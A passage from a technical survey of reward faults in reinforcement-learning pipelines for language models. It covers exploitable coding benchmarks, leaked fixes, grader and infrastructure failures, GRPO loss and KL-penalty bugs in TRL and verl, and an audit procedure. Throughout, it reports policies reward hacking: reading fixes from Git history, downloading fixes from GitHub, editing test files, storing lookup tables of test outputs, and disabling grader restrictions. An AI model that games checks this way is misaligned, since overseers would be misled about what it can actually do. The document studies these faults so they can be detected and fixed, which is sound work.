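The rates are not fully comparable. For SWE-smith, Rajan left out 280 of 3,973 patches because their text matched the gold fix. Counting these as correct would lower the rate from 6.9 percent to about 6.4, if the 12 repositories, which were not a random sample, resemble the other 111. The Open-SWE-Traces sample is more representative because it covers 229 repositories in proportion to their size, but its review was stricter. Eight patches that only one model considered wrong did not get a final review, and counting them as wrong would raise the rate to 4.4 percent. In all three sets, models wrote the test inputs and made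 every judgment about whether a patch was wrong.

The gold fix was sometimes the problem. In 15 of the harmless SWE-smith cases, the policy's patch followed the issue more closely than the gold fix did. Those issues were written by a language model and did not match the reference behavior. In two of the nine wrong fixes from Open-SWE-Traces, the tests checked only unrelated changes that the developers had bundled with the fix, so a patch that ignored the issue could earn a reward of 1.

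Rajan examined only patches that had passed, so the audit can't detect tests that reject correct work. Rajan cites an OpenAI audit of SWE-bench Verified that found such tests in at least 59.4 percent of 138 hard tasks. Hard tasks will have this fault more often than the full set, because a test that rejects correct fixes makes a task look hard.

### Repairing the tests automatically

Adding a test can stop a test suite from accepting a wrong patch, but the new test may also reject the correct one. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write such tests for the tasks that most needed them, then ran each test on the gold patch. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9 percent) failed on the gold patch. One expected a Django function that encodes HTML to decode it, and another imported a module incorrectly. Adding a faulty test like these to a training environment would be worse than leaving the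 false positive, because the correct fix would then receive a reward of 0 in every rollout.

Running the new test on the gold patch catches this fault with little extra work, but it doesn't show that the test rejects the exploit. Rajan first had a language model read the test and the exploit and judge whether the test would block the exploit. Rajan later ran the tests and got conclusive results for 61 that the model had predicted would work. Of these, 31 worked, 14 failed on the gold patch, and 16 passed on both the gold patch and the exploit, so they blocked nothing. In the run without the gold-patch check, the model classified seven of eight hackable tasks as repaired, but execution confirmed only one.

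Rajan's own pipeline had two faults that raised no errors. The repair program looked up exploits by their position in a results file, but a later run had overwritten the file, so 19 of the 20 exploits the program targeted were not the ones Rajan had verified. A separate script applied the parts of a patch that still fitted, dropped the rest and ran the tests. The first version of the paper had reported nine of 11 tasks repaired.

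The latest version does better, with tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in SWE-smith's data. Each test passes on the gold fix and fails on the wrong one. But this standard is easier to meet than the earlier one, which required blocking every known exploit for a task. A test that rejects one wrong patch can still accept a slightly different one.

Human repair also leaves some tasks exploitable. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, repaired or retired 480 of its 731 tasks in 404 engineer-hours. Rajan then used Sonnet 5.5 to attack 100 tasks from the new version, making one attempt at each with the tests visible and one without, and found exploits in 23. One exploit replaced a program for rewriting search queries with a table of the 16 queries in the tests.

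For scientific tasks, where the output is a set of numbers or a map, Rajan used a method closer to verifier fuzzing. A script damaged the reference outputs in known ways, such as scaling them or shuffling the rows. Of 40 graders, five accepted outputs that were clearly wrong, and the language-model attacks had missed all five. One checked only the number of rows and the minimum value of each table, so it gave full reward even when the locations in the table were not numbers.

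### Cheap scores in larger programs

Some coding environments require a complete program instead of a bug fix, and give partial credit for each test passed. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) reports on many of these. The company General Reasoning trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work in teams of up to nine agents, using 147 environments, and audited the environments throughout the run. It merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories. It found many of the faults by examining the policy's rollouts, after code reviews had missed them.

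When most tests expect the same result, a program can earn substantial partial credit by always returning that result. In a task to build a graphics driver, 93 percent of the visible tests of one function expected it to report failure. A driver whose function always reported failure earned about 80 percent of each of the three best scores, which ranged from 0.71 to 0.76. The best honest driver scored 0.37. In another task, a WebAssembly interpreter that printed an error for every input scored three-quarters as much as the best honest one, and 53 of 225 sessions ended with exactly that score.

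Multiplying two pass rates can still reward random guessing. One cryptography environment asked the program to distinguish valid from invalid inputs, and multiplied its accuracy on the two groups. A program that calls everything valid gets 1 × 0 = 0, but one that guesses at random gets 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The team estimated that guessing would have scored about 12,200 points in total, eight times as much as a partial but honest implementation. They switched to Youden's J, which adds the two accuracies and subtracts 1. It gives 0 for both the constant answer and the random guess, and 1 for a perfect program.

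Policies also wrote lookup tables. In a task to build a C compiler, the container held the test programs and an existing compiler needed for other steps. One agent ran the existing compiler on every test program and stored the outputs. The environment graded submissions on altered copies of the programs to catch this, but the alterations only changed names and spacing. The agent's table ignored both and matched all 518 altered programs, scoring 1,247 points against 289 for the best legitimate compiler. With deeper alterations, such as redundant parentheses, the table missed 98.6 percent of the programs. Zarov and colleagues consider newly generated test programs the complete fix.

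A third kind of shortcut is to pass the work to existing software. The team found a database server, supposedly written in Rust, that just started a Python server. A sandbox should have prevented this, but it couldn't start under the container's settings, so the grader ran the program with full access, without warning. The team now inspects the source code and the build before running anything, because restricting a program at run time doesn't reveal what it contains.

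### Leaked answers

A copied fix behaves exactly like the gold patch, so it passes every comparison described so far. Detecting the copying requires inspecting the rollout or the container's contents.

Answers most often leak through the repository's Git history, which records every version of the code. A task built from an old version may still contain the later ones. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that users of SWE-bench Verified found agents searching this history for later versions of the code. It also reports that Scale AI, an evaluation company, found models looking up benchmark answers online. Blocking access to Hugging Face, which hosts many benchmarks, reduced performance by about 15 percent.

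Du and colleagues saw the same behavior in training. They list six faults that separated the reward from the work, and give rates for four of them, measured before they added defenses:

| Fault | Rate | Defense |
|---|---|---|
| The policy reads the fix in the repository's history | 4.6–20.5% | Hide the history while the policy works and restore it for grading |
| The policy downloads the fix | 1.9% | Restrict the network from outside the policy's control |
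| The policy edits the test files | 2.4–19.4% | Add the tests only at grading and undo any edits to them |
| The grader applies the gold patch itself | 2.5% | Remove the task |
| The grader needs the network | not given | Package everything that grading requires |
| The repository is not fully built | not given | Stop and report a setup failure instead of a zero |

The 2.5 percent refers to tasks the team inspected. The paper gives no unit for the other rates, which are probably shares of rollouts, and does not explain why two of them vary so much.

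When the grader applies the gold patch, every rollout should pass, whatever the policy did. The task then gives GRPO no learning signal but is logged as solved. The damage could be greater if the gold patch fails to apply on top of some edits, because a rollout that changed the right lines might then score 0 while one that changed nothing scores 1.

Du and colleagues later kept only tasks that a model had solved in one, two or three of four attempts, so that rewards would vary within a group. This filter also removes tasks that always pass because of a faulty grader and tasks that always fail because of a broken container. It is less likely to remove tasks with leaked fixes. If the model finds the leaked fix in only two of the four attempts, the task appears to be of medium difficulty, so the filter keeps it.

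Zarov and colleagues found leaks or broken tasks in several open collections:

| Collection | Fault | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-rebench V2 | Feedback on a failed attempt named every hidden test and its result | Report only correctness, scores and counts |
| SWE-smith | The inserted bug appeared as a recent edit that the policy could undo | Rebuild the repository with the bug as part of the starting version |
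| SWE-Gym and OpenSWE | The history included the developers' later fix | Rebuild the repository so that nothing after the starting version is reachable |
| Xiaomi's MiMo coding tasks | The finished code was still on the main branch in 519 of 2,698 tasks | The same |
| R2E-Gym | Some tasks had an empty problem statement | Filter them out |
| TMax-15K | 982 tasks lacked the reference programs they needed | Supply the programs or drop the tasks |

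The most widespread leak across all of the team's environments, including private ones, was in the feedback. In 60 environments, a tool's output, an error message or attached data exposed some form of the reference answer to the model. These leaks are easy to create by accident, because a developer who adds detail to an error message for debugging may not realize that the policy will read it too.

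When one route was closed, the policy often took another. After the team cleaned the history in OpenSWE, 24 of 66 sessions in one audit fetched the repository or the fix from GitHub. Those sessions had an average reward of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the rest, so they accounted for almost 90 percent of the audit's total reward. Training on the audited sessions would mostly have taught the policy to download fixes. In SWE-rebench V2, 11 of the 19 sessions with full reward involved downloads.

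Some tasks need to install packages, so the team could not disconnect every container. It filters requests on a separate machine, where the policy can't change the rules, and tightens those rules after setup but before the policy's first command. Even on trusted websites, the rules must block the project and its copies by name, because a public package registry may offer a later release of the project that the policy has to fix.

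Hidden tests need similar care because the agents in these environments had administrator rights and could rewrite almost any file in the container, including the tools a grader might use to check for tampering. Zarov and colleagues keep reference answers outside the container, copy hidden tests in only when grading starts, and compare important files with a record made at setup. One of their graders had read its result from a file that the agent could have written in advance. Checks like these can also block legitimate programs, and the team had to correct blocked builds or hidden results in 23 environments.

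### The figure for Xiaomi's environments

Xiaomi released the MiMo-V2.6 models in September 2026 (TechNode, *Xiaomi open-sources MiMo-V2.6 models after scaling reinforcement learning*, 2026). In November, *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* (CMLKevin and Sun, 2026) gave a much higher figure for Xiaomi's tasks, stating that two-thirds of the open-sourced MiMo v2.6 environments had leaks in their Git logs. The post mainly proposes an auditing service and contains no count of its own. It links to a blog post by Vals AI, a model evaluation company, which made the claim about coding tasks, not environments.

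The distinction matters because one environment can hold thousands of tasks. Zarov and colleagues treat Xiaomi's coding tasks as a single environment, in which 519 of 2,698 tasks, or 19 percent, had the finished code on the main branch. Two-thirds of the same pool would be about 1,800. The counts may differ because a fix can remain in a repository's history without being on the main branch, or because they refer to different releases. The lower figure is safer to cite because its definition and denominator are clear, but it covers only leaks through the main branch.

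Neither figure measures how often Xiaomi's own policy used the leaked code. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), published in January, has an appendix on reward hacking in SWE-bench, so the company knew about the general problem. It may have trained with protections that are missing from the released tasks.

### Failures recorded as scores

A container can run out of memory, lose its connection or fail to install a package. If the software reports the failure as an error, the trainer can repeat the rollout or discard it. If the software returns a reward of 0 instead, the trainer can't distinguish the failure from a wrong patch.

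Such zeros correlate with the agent's behavior. Suppose four rollouts all produce a correct patch, but two of them also run the project's full test suite and exceed the memory limit. The rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0, and GRPO makes the two more careful rollouts less likely. Zarov and colleagues stress this connection. They fixed problems that ended sessions early in 49 environments, wrong grades or broken tasks in 34, and interference between agents working at the same time in 24. These counts overlap because one environment could have several faults.

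Du and colleagues give a rollout a weight of 0 if the infrastructure failed and 1 otherwise, so a rollout with an infrastructure failure affects neither the update nor its group's average. They trained the same model with three agent harnesses, the programs that connect a model to its tools. The rule excluded 7.1 percent of rollouts with Claude Code, 6.4 percent with OpenCode and 2.4 percent with OpenHands. Timeouts were the main cause with Claude Code, and failed setup was the main cause with OpenCode. The share of unusable rewards therefore depends on the harness as well as the containers.

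The same failures distort evaluation. In one run, setup failures kept all but 60 of 172 rollouts from reaching the tests. The validation score dropped from 0.556 to 0.150, which looked like a collapse of the policy. If the other 112 rollouts counted as zeros, the 60 that reached the tests averaged about 0.43. In a separate comparison, Du and colleagues evaluated the same starting model four times. The scores differed by up to 2.4 percentage points when failures counted as zeros, and by 0.8 points when the team excluded them. The larger difference is over a third of the 6.4-point gain the paper reports from training with OpenHands.

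Leaving out failures is safe only if the policy can't cause them. Zarov and colleagues considered making the grader stop with an error whenever its protective restrictions failed to start, but rejected the idea because an agent could disable the restrictions on purpose and turn every bad grade into a missing one. Time limits could create the same problem. Du and colleagues exclude rollouts that run out of time but keep the score of those that use up their allowed turns or tokens, so a policy that is about to fail could avoid a zero by starting an endless command.

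## From score to weight update

Even when the grader's score is correct, the trainer can compute the wrong update from it. The trainer first combines the score with any other rewards and compares the total with those of the other responses in the group. It then assigns the result to individual tokens, adds a KL penalty if the run has one, and averages over the batch. Published methods differ at each step, and a single library setting often switches between them.

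### Combining rewards

If a run has K reward functions, the usual total for rollout i is

R_i = w_1 r_i1 + w_2 r_i2 + … + w_K r_iK

where r_ik is the score from function k and w_k is that function's weight. By default, TRL computes this total and then normalizes it within the group to get the advantage. The `normalize_then_sum` setting reverses the order. According to Hugging Face, it normalizes each function's scores within the group, adds up the results with the weights, and then normalizes again over the whole batch.

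The order matters if a user builds the size of a bonus into the function itself. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, good formatting scores 0.1, and the user leaves both weights at 1. In a group of four, two responses are correct but badly formatted and two are wrong but well formatted:

| Responses | Accuracy score | Format score | Advantage if TRL adds first | Advantage if TRL normalizes first |
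|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two correct, badly formatted | 1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Two wrong, well formatted | 0 | 0.1 | −1 | 0 |

If normalization comes first, it stretches the 0.1 to the same scale as the accuracy score, so the two cancel out and the policy learns nothing from the group. The user could avoid this by returning 1 for good formatting and setting that function's weight to 0.1. The log doesn't show the problem, because each function's average score is the same whether or not normalization comes first.

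Many runs also subtract a length penalty. The one in DAPO, a training recipe from 2025, grows gradually as a response of n tokens approaches the limit L:

| Length of the response | Penalty |
|---|---|
| n ≤ L − B | 0 |
| L − B < n ≤ L | (L − B − n) / B |
| n > L | −1 |

B sets how early the penalty starts. If L is 4,000 and B is 1,000, a response of 3,020 tokens loses only 0.02. But suppose all four responses in a group are correct and only this one exceeds 3,000 tokens. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0.98, and normalization gives the long response an advantage of −1.73, the same as if it had been the only wrong answer in the group.

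### Scaling within the group

This magnification comes from dividing by the group's standard deviation. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, recommend removing the division, as part of a variant they call Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"). They point out that the division gives extra weight to questions the policy almost always or almost never solves, because their rewards vary least.

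With eight rollouts and rewards of 0 or 1, a correct response has an advantage of +1 if four of the eight are correct, and +2.65, the maximum for a group of eight, if it is the only one. If the policy can't solve a question and the verifier wrongly accepts one response, that response also gets +2.65. The division therefore gives a lone false positive more influence than a correct answer to a question of medium difficulty.

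TRL can instead divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch, or not divide at all. Without the division, the size of the reward again affects the size of the update. In a run that mixes math problems worth 1 point with programming problems worth 5, the programming problems get up to five times the weight. A team that turns off the scaling to follow Dr. GRPO may therefore change the balance between its tasks unless it rescales its rewards.

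### Assigning the advantage to tokens

GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, while PPO calculates one for each token. PPO starts from the rewards that arrive at or after token t:

G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

Training code usually assigns the score to the last token of a response. If the discount factor γ is 1, the score counts fully for every token. In game-playing research, γ is often 0.99. With that value, the first token of a 1,000-token response would receive only 0.00004 of the score, and the policy would learn mainly from the end of its responses. The run would raise no error, and the logged reward would still be the full score.

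The trainer then limits the update. In the version that Lambert gives for both PPO and GRPO, each token contributes

min( ratio × A, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

where A is the advantage and the ratio compares the token's current probability with its probability when the policy sampled it. TRL and verl both set ε to 0.2 by default. DAPO uses a higher upper limit of 0.28, and TRL also offers a method called CISPO, which clips the ratio but keeps every token in the update.

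The formula does not limit every large ratio. If A is −1 and a token has become ten times as likely, the first term is −10 and the second is −1.2. The minimum is −10, so that token counts ten times as much as usual. TRL has a setting called `delta` that caps the ratio in such cases, but it is off by default. Changing ε also has no effect under TRL's defaults, because the trainer makes one update per batch and the ratio is still 1 when it computes the gradient.

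Masking decides which tokens count. With a mask m_t of 1 for tokens to include and 0 for the rest, the average loss is

loss = Σ m_t ℓ_t / Σ m_t

where ℓ_t is the loss at token t. Trainers mask padding, the prompt and any text that came from a tool. TRL can also mask responses that hit the length limit, as DAPO recommends, so that an unfinished response doesn't count as a wrong one. If many responses hit the limit, the mask may contain only zeros. Unsloth's *Advanced RL Documentation* warns that the KL penalty can then become NaN ("not a number"), which is at least easy to see in a log.

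Excluding timed-out rollouts also creates a less visible incentive, because a policy that is about to give a wrong answer can avoid the penalty by continuing to the limit.

### Averaging over tokens

The trainer finally has to average the loss over responses of different lengths. Suppose a batch contains two wrong answers, of 10 and 100 tokens, and both have an advantage of −1. (A real group would also contain better responses.) The three common methods give each token a different share of the penalty:

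| Method | TRL setting | verl setting | Each token of the short answer | Each token of the long answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average within each response, then over responses | `grpo` | `seq-mean-token-mean` | −0.05 | −0.005 |
| Average over all tokens in the batch | `dapo` | `token-mean` | −0.009 | −0.009 |
| Divide by a constant, here 200 tokens per response | `dr_grpo` | `seq-mean-token-sum-norm` | −0.0025 | −0.0025 |

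The first method, from the original GRPO paper, gives each answer the same total penalty, so each token of the long answer gets a tenth as much as each token of the short one. The other two methods give every token the same penalty, so the long answer gets ten times the total penalty.

Liu and colleagues call the first method's effect a length bias. Longer wrong answers receive a smaller penalty per token, and shorter correct answers receive a larger reward per token. A policy that is often wrong therefore tends to write more. DeepSeek had reported that its R1-Zero model's responses grew steadily longer during training, which many readers took as a sign that the model was learning to reason at greater length. Liu and colleagues argue that the averaging may partly explain this growth.

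To test this, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on math problems with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, which divides by a constant. Under GRPO, responses kept growing even after the reward had nearly stopped improving. Dr. GRPO limited this growth and made wrong answers on the benchmarks much shorter, without reducing accuracy. But Dr. GRPO also removes the division by the standard deviation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of averaging.

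*RL in Name Only?* (2025) gives some independent support. A fine-tuning method similar to GRPO led to longer outputs when it used both correct and wrong responses than when it used only correct ones. But the bias doesn't explain every GRPO result. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training on only good responses with training on only bad ones, and found the same trends when it repeated the experiments with the corrected loss.

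The length bias predates GRPO. In March 2025, Liu and colleagues examined the PPO losses in TRL, OpenRLHF, verl and two smaller projects. All five had the bias because they divided by length, which the PPO formula does not do. Liu and colleagues suspect that developers carried this division over from pretraining, where it is harmless because every block of text has the same length. This is a clear silent deviation, since a team could accurately describe its algorithm as PPO and still train with a different loss.

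Both verl and TRL now average the loss over all tokens by default. TRL changed its default in August 2025, according to Pan's *From RL Papers to Framework Code* (2026). nano-verl's *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)*, a copy of a page from verl's documentation, warns that the loss in the original GRPO paper may be unstable with long reasoning. Anyone reproducing that loss has to override the default in either library. A TRL script that relied on the old default trains with a different loss after an upgrade.

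Averaging over all tokens still leaves a small length bias, because the total number of tokens is in the denominator. If the long answer in the example grew to 1,000 tokens, the penalty on each token in the batch would fall from 0.009 to 0.001. In a batch of several hundred responses, one long answer would barely change the penalty per token, but a general increase in length would still reduce it.

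TRL's `bnpo` setting averages over the tokens in each local batch, so the loss depends on how many responses each GPU processes at once. With one response per GPU, it equals the original GRPO loss. Two teams with identical scripts and the same total batch size can therefore train with different losses if one team's GPUs have less memory and process fewer responses at once.

### Putting the KL penalty in the reward or in the loss

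Early RLHF subtracted the KL penalty from the reward, while GRPO adds it to the loss. Calculating the exact penalty would require a sum over every possible response, so trainers estimate it from the tokens that the policy sampled. The documentation of several libraries refers to three estimates by the names k1, k2 and k3:

k1 = log(π / π_ref)

k2 = ½ (log(π / π_ref))²

k3 = π_ref / π − 1 − log(π_ref / π)

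Here π and π_ref are the probabilities of the sampled token under the policy and the reference model. The averages of k1 and k3 over many samples both approach the true KL divergence, but k3 usually varies less from sample to sample.

An accurate estimate of the penalty does not guarantee a correct gradient. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, explain that changing the policy affects the average in two ways. It changes the value of the estimate for each token, and it changes how often the policy samples that token. The full gradient therefore has two terms:

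∇k + k ∇log π

When the penalty is in the loss, automatic differentiation computes only ∇k. When it is in the reward, the trainer treats k as a constant and computes only k ∇log π. Each placement therefore omits the term the other computes, and whether this matters depends on which estimate is used for k.

To see the difference, suppose the policy gives two tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, while the reference model gives each 0.5. The correct penalty should lower the first token's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. The third column gives the average gradient for that logit, where a positive number moves the policy back towards the reference. The last column gives results from *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025), which reports training runs with four of the combinations.

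| Estimate | Placement | Average gradient | Effect in the example | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | Reward | 0.22 | Correct | Stable |
| k1 | Loss | 0 | No penalty | Unstable |
| k3 | Reward | −0.08 | Pushes the policy away from the reference | Collapsed |
| k3 | Loss | 0.30 | Pulls the policy back, but by the wrong amount | Stable |
| k2 | Loss | 0.22 | Correct | Not tested |

With k1 in the loss, the two tokens' gradients cancel out on average, so the penalty adds only noise. Shah and colleagues tried four penalty coefficients between 0.05 and 1. A Qwen model became unstable at 0.1 and at 1, and a Llama model at every value except 0.1. One might expect this irregular pattern from noise, since a working penalty would normally have a more consistent effect as it grew.

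In the example, k3 in the reward has the wrong sign because k3 is larger for the second token (0.58) than for the first (0.10), and the policy already chooses the second token less often than the reference does. Subtracting k3 from the reward penalizes the second token more, so the policy chooses it even less often. This probably contributed to the collapse that Shah and colleagues observed.

The combination in GRPO, k3 in the loss, has a subtler error. Tang and Munos show that for a single choice it minimizes the KL divergence with the two models swapped. Both versions are zero when the policy equals the reference, but they lead to different policies once there is also a reward. For a reward r and penalty coefficient β, the best policies are:

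| Penalty | Probability of a response under the best policy |
|---|---|
| Intended KL | proportional to π_ref exp(r / β) |
| Swapped KL | β π_ref / (λ − r), where λ makes the probabilities add up to 1 |

Suppose the reference model assigns equal probability to a right and a wrong answer, the right one earns a reward of 1 and the wrong one 0, and β is 0.1. The best policy then gives the wrong answer about 0.005 percent of the time under the intended penalty and nearly 5 percent of the time under the swapped penalty.

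In ordinary training the difference may be small. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on math, both with k3 in the loss and with a correct gradient, and the two methods gave a similar trade-off between reward and drift. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, where the two models start far apart. The correct gradient steadily reduced the KL divergence, while k3 in the loss made little progress. Long training runs that move far from the reference could have the same problem, but the paper didn't test them.

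Correcting the gradient for each token still ignores the token's effect on later tokens. An unusual word early in a response can lead to many more, and a penalty that treats each token separately doesn't count those against the first. In the imitation experiment, accounting for the whole sequence reduced the KL divergence faster. On math problems, Shah and colleagues likewise got their best results from k1 in the reward, the only one of their four combinations that gives the correct gradient for whole sequences.

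Tang and Munos list TRL and Ai2's training library, Open Instruct, among the projects that may have these problems, and they regard k3 in the loss as a bug. But DeepSeek's pseudocode for GRPO describes the same calculation, so an auditor who checks the code only against the pseudocode will miss that it deviates from the stated aim of limiting the KL divergence.

Putting the KL penalty in the reward creates another risk under GRPO, because the trainer then normalizes the penalty together with the score. If every response in a group is correct, the rewards differ only in their KL penalties, and normalization magnifies these small differences as it did the length penalty of 0.02.

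Many runs use no KL penalty. TRL's default coefficient is 0, and verl users who choose GRPO have to turn on `use_kl_loss` themselves. TRL logs the KL divergence only if the coefficient is non-zero, so the default dashboard doesn't show how far the policy has drifted. Logging it would not by itself reveal a faulty penalty, because the KL divergence can rise and then wander in a healthy run with no penalty, as RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* shows.

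### A fault in TRL's KL correction

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) describes a fault in this part of TRL that changed updates without changing any scores. A contributor found it by comparing the code with DeepSeek's specification, and TRL pull request 6594 addressed it.

The fault was in an optional correction to the KL penalty. The correction multiplies each token's KL estimate, k, by the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability at sampling. As Shah and colleagues explain, this gives the right gradient for a token-level penalty in the loss, because the ratio supplies the missing term k ∇log π. Some methods, such as GSPO from the Qwen team, use a single ratio for the whole response in the main part of the loss. When a user chose the single ratio, TRL also applied it to the KL penalty, which still needed a separate ratio for each token.

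Bajaj's formula compares the policy with the reference model and averages the ratios. The formula in TRL's documentation compares the policy with the one that sampled the response and averages the logarithms of the ratios. The following example uses TRL's documented formula.

Suppose a response has two tokens with KL estimates of 0.10 and 0.58. Before the first update on a batch, every ratio is 1, so the faulty and correct code calculate the same loss, but their gradients differ. In the missing term, the correct code weights the two tokens by 0.10 and 0.58, while the faulty code weights both by the average, 0.34. The faulty update therefore doesn't distinguish between the token that has drifted from the reference and the one that has hardly moved.

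Bajaj writes that the fault affected any GRPO run with the setting `importance_sampling_level="sequence"`. This is too broad. When version 1.6.0 was TRL's latest stable release, a run needed three settings that all differed from the defaults:

| Setting | Default | Needed for the fault |
|---|---|---|
| `beta`, the KL coefficient | 0 | Any other value |
| `use_bias_correction_kl` | False | True |
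| `importance_sampling_level` | `token` | `sequence` |

The example GSPO configuration in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* sets `beta` to 0, so anyone who copied it was unaffected. TRL's `luspo` loss also requires sequence-level ratios, so combining it with a corrected KL penalty would have triggered the bug. Pan found that by October 2026 TRL applied the correction whenever `beta` was non-zero. In any version with this behavior but without the fix, sequence-level ratios and a non-zero `beta` would have been enough to trigger the bug.

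Bajaj also states that the loss fell normally during affected runs and that rewards and benchmark results looked healthy, but presents no data from such a run, so the size of the damage is unknown. A normal-looking loss would be weak evidence anyway. With one update per batch, the advantages in a group cancel out, so the main part of the GRPO loss is close to zero however well the policy is learning. In a forum thread titled *Huggingface trl GRPO loss is always zero*, a reply told a user that the model was definitely training.

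Bajaj's summary table lists an audit of the per-token ratios as a way to detect the fault. This conflicts with Bajaj's strongest claim, that no measurement during training could have revealed the fault without a comparison to the specification. The audit needs only numbers that the trainer already has. After the first update on a batch, the tokens' ratios start to differ, but the faulty code would still multiply every KL estimate in a response by the same number.

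If the trainer makes only one update per batch, all the ratios equal 1 and this audit will turn up nothing, but a gradient test would still work. Shah and colleagues checked KL gradients on a tiny model of binary sequences, for which they could calculate the exact answer. A developer could similarly compare the gradient of TRL's loss, with `sequence` selected, to the exact gradient of the token-level penalty. This requires calculus but not DeepSeek's specification. Bajaj is right about the standard curves for loss, reward and benchmarks, but the claim about all possible measurements is wrong.

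### What users report

The standard curves are all that most users see, so few of them could have reported any of these faults. Pan's study gives an idea of how rarely users report training problems at all. It covers seven open-source libraries, including verl, TRL, OpenRLHF and NVIDIA's NeMo-RL. Users and developers opened 7,075 issues and discussions in them between January 2025 and October 2026. Pan searched these threads for keywords, read the 648 matches and found 48 that reported a training failure:

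| Failure | Threads |
|---|---|
| Collapse or divergence with no cause named | 23 |
| Different probabilities in the inference engine and the trainer | 12 |
| Drift in response length | 5 |
| Outdated rollouts | 3 |
| Growing KL penalty | 3 |
| Groups with no learning signal | 1 |
| Instability in a mixture-of-experts model | 1 |

The count is a lower bound. Pan also read 250 random threads that the keywords didn't match and found no failures. With that sample, the true rate among unmatched threads could still be as high as about 1.2 percent, which would add roughly 77 reports. Even then, fewer than 2 percent of all threads would contain a report of a training failure.

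These counts also include failures that may not be reward bugs. In nearly half of the reports, the user saw a run collapse but could not name the cause, which might have been a bad reward, an unstable optimizer or something else. Collapses are also the easiest failures to notice. A run with a length bias or a weakened KL penalty can finish with a plausible curve, so the user has no reason to report it. A lack of bug reports about a reward setting is therefore poor evidence that the setting works.

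People found the length bias and the KL faults by checking code against formulas and specifications. Even a published correction may take a long time to reach users. In June 2025, a NeMo-RL developer added an option to use the gradient that Tang and Munos recommend, then withdrew it because experiments showed no gain. About a year later, a bug fix made that gradient standard for every run with a KL penalty. Withdrawing it was understandable, because the correction changes little in runs that stay close to the reference model, but a known error stayed in the library because it did not visibly harm the test runs.

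Of 1,598 papers that proposed a general training method between January 2025 and June 2026, Pan found that only 37 had their method added to any of the seven libraries. Most of the 1,598 propose improvements rather than corrections, so the figure doesn't measure how often libraries ignore known bugs. Dr. GRPO is a correction, and six of the seven libraries added it, the first before the paper appeared. In TRL and verl, users have to select it, so most of them may still train without it.

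## How an audit is done and which checks catch faults

Because users seldom report reward faults, finding one usually takes a deliberate search. An audit compares the intended reward with the applied one, using the code, the data and the records of a run. It can go in this order:

1. Write the intended reward as a specification, with a row for every situation that can arise.
2. Trace every place in the code that reads or changes the reward.
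3. Run hand-scored cases through the whole path.
4. Plant known faults and see whether the checks notice them.
5. Recompute the rewards from raw logs and compare them with the ones the trainer used.
6. Read rollouts from late in training.

### A toy pipeline with one fault

Suppose a team trains a policy on math problems with GRPO, using four rollouts per problem. The checker sometimes needs a long time to simplify an expression, so the code gives it five seconds:

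```python
def passes(response, reference):
    try:
        return check(response, reference, timeout=5)
    except TimeoutError:
        return False

def reward(response, reference):
    return 1.0 if passes(response, reference) else 0.0
```

The log contains 4,000 rollouts, of which 2,400 are correct. The checker ran out of time on 200, including 160 of the correct ones, so the logged accuracy is 56 percent instead of 60.

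The auditor starts with the specification:

| Situation | Intended reward |
|---|---|
| The checker accepts the answer | 1 |
| The checker rejects the answer | 0 |
| The response contains no answer | 0 |
| The checker runs out of time | None, and the trainer leaves the rollout out |

The last row depends on how the team wants to score an answer whose check didn't finish, which it may never have decided. If the documentation gives only the rule "1 if correct, 0 otherwise", it doesn't cover this case. A team that expects its policy to learn to cause timeouts might prefer to score these answers zero, and the code would then be right.

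An auditor can find the fault in this example by tracing the code, but not by searching for the word "reward", which leads to the second function, where nothing looks wrong. The fault is in `passes`, so the auditor has to follow the calls from the sampled text to the advantage and note every default value, type conversion and exception handler along the way. This takes a minute here, but in a large library with dozens of handlers, an auditor could easily miss the faulty one.

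Hand-scored cases catch the fault only if one of them is slow to check, because ordinary responses would all get the right reward. The specification has a row for slow checks, so the auditor knows to include one, and can create it by making the checker sleep for ten seconds. The code then returns a reward of 0, when the specification says it should return no reward. Running the gold patch through a coding task's grader is the same kind of test.

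Good test cases also include rollouts that should lose reward. *HERALD* (2026) tests rewards for search agents by altering one feature of a rollout, for example deleting the search but keeping the final answer. When the reward depended only on the answer, this alteration succeeded every time, as did citing a made-up document. A stricter reward stopped both on all 593 questions tried, though the true success rate could still be as high as 0.50 percent. Even with the stricter reward, citing a real document that the agent had never retrieved succeeded in 4.3 to 6.7 percent of cases, depending on how the test chose the document. In the harsher version of that test, the altered rollouts scored 0.489 lower on average, so an auditor who looked only at the average would have missed the successes.

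The auditor next tests the audit's own checks by planting a second fault in the toy pipeline, forcing 1 percent of verifier checks to time out. Logged accuracy falls by about 0.6 points, which is too small to notice on a curve because the sampling error for 4,000 rollouts is 0.8 points. A count of completed verifier checks would fall by 1 percent and reveal the fault. The team learns that its dashboard can't show this kind of fault and that it should log the count. Fuzzing, which Ray used on verifiers alone, can supply many of the faulty inputs.

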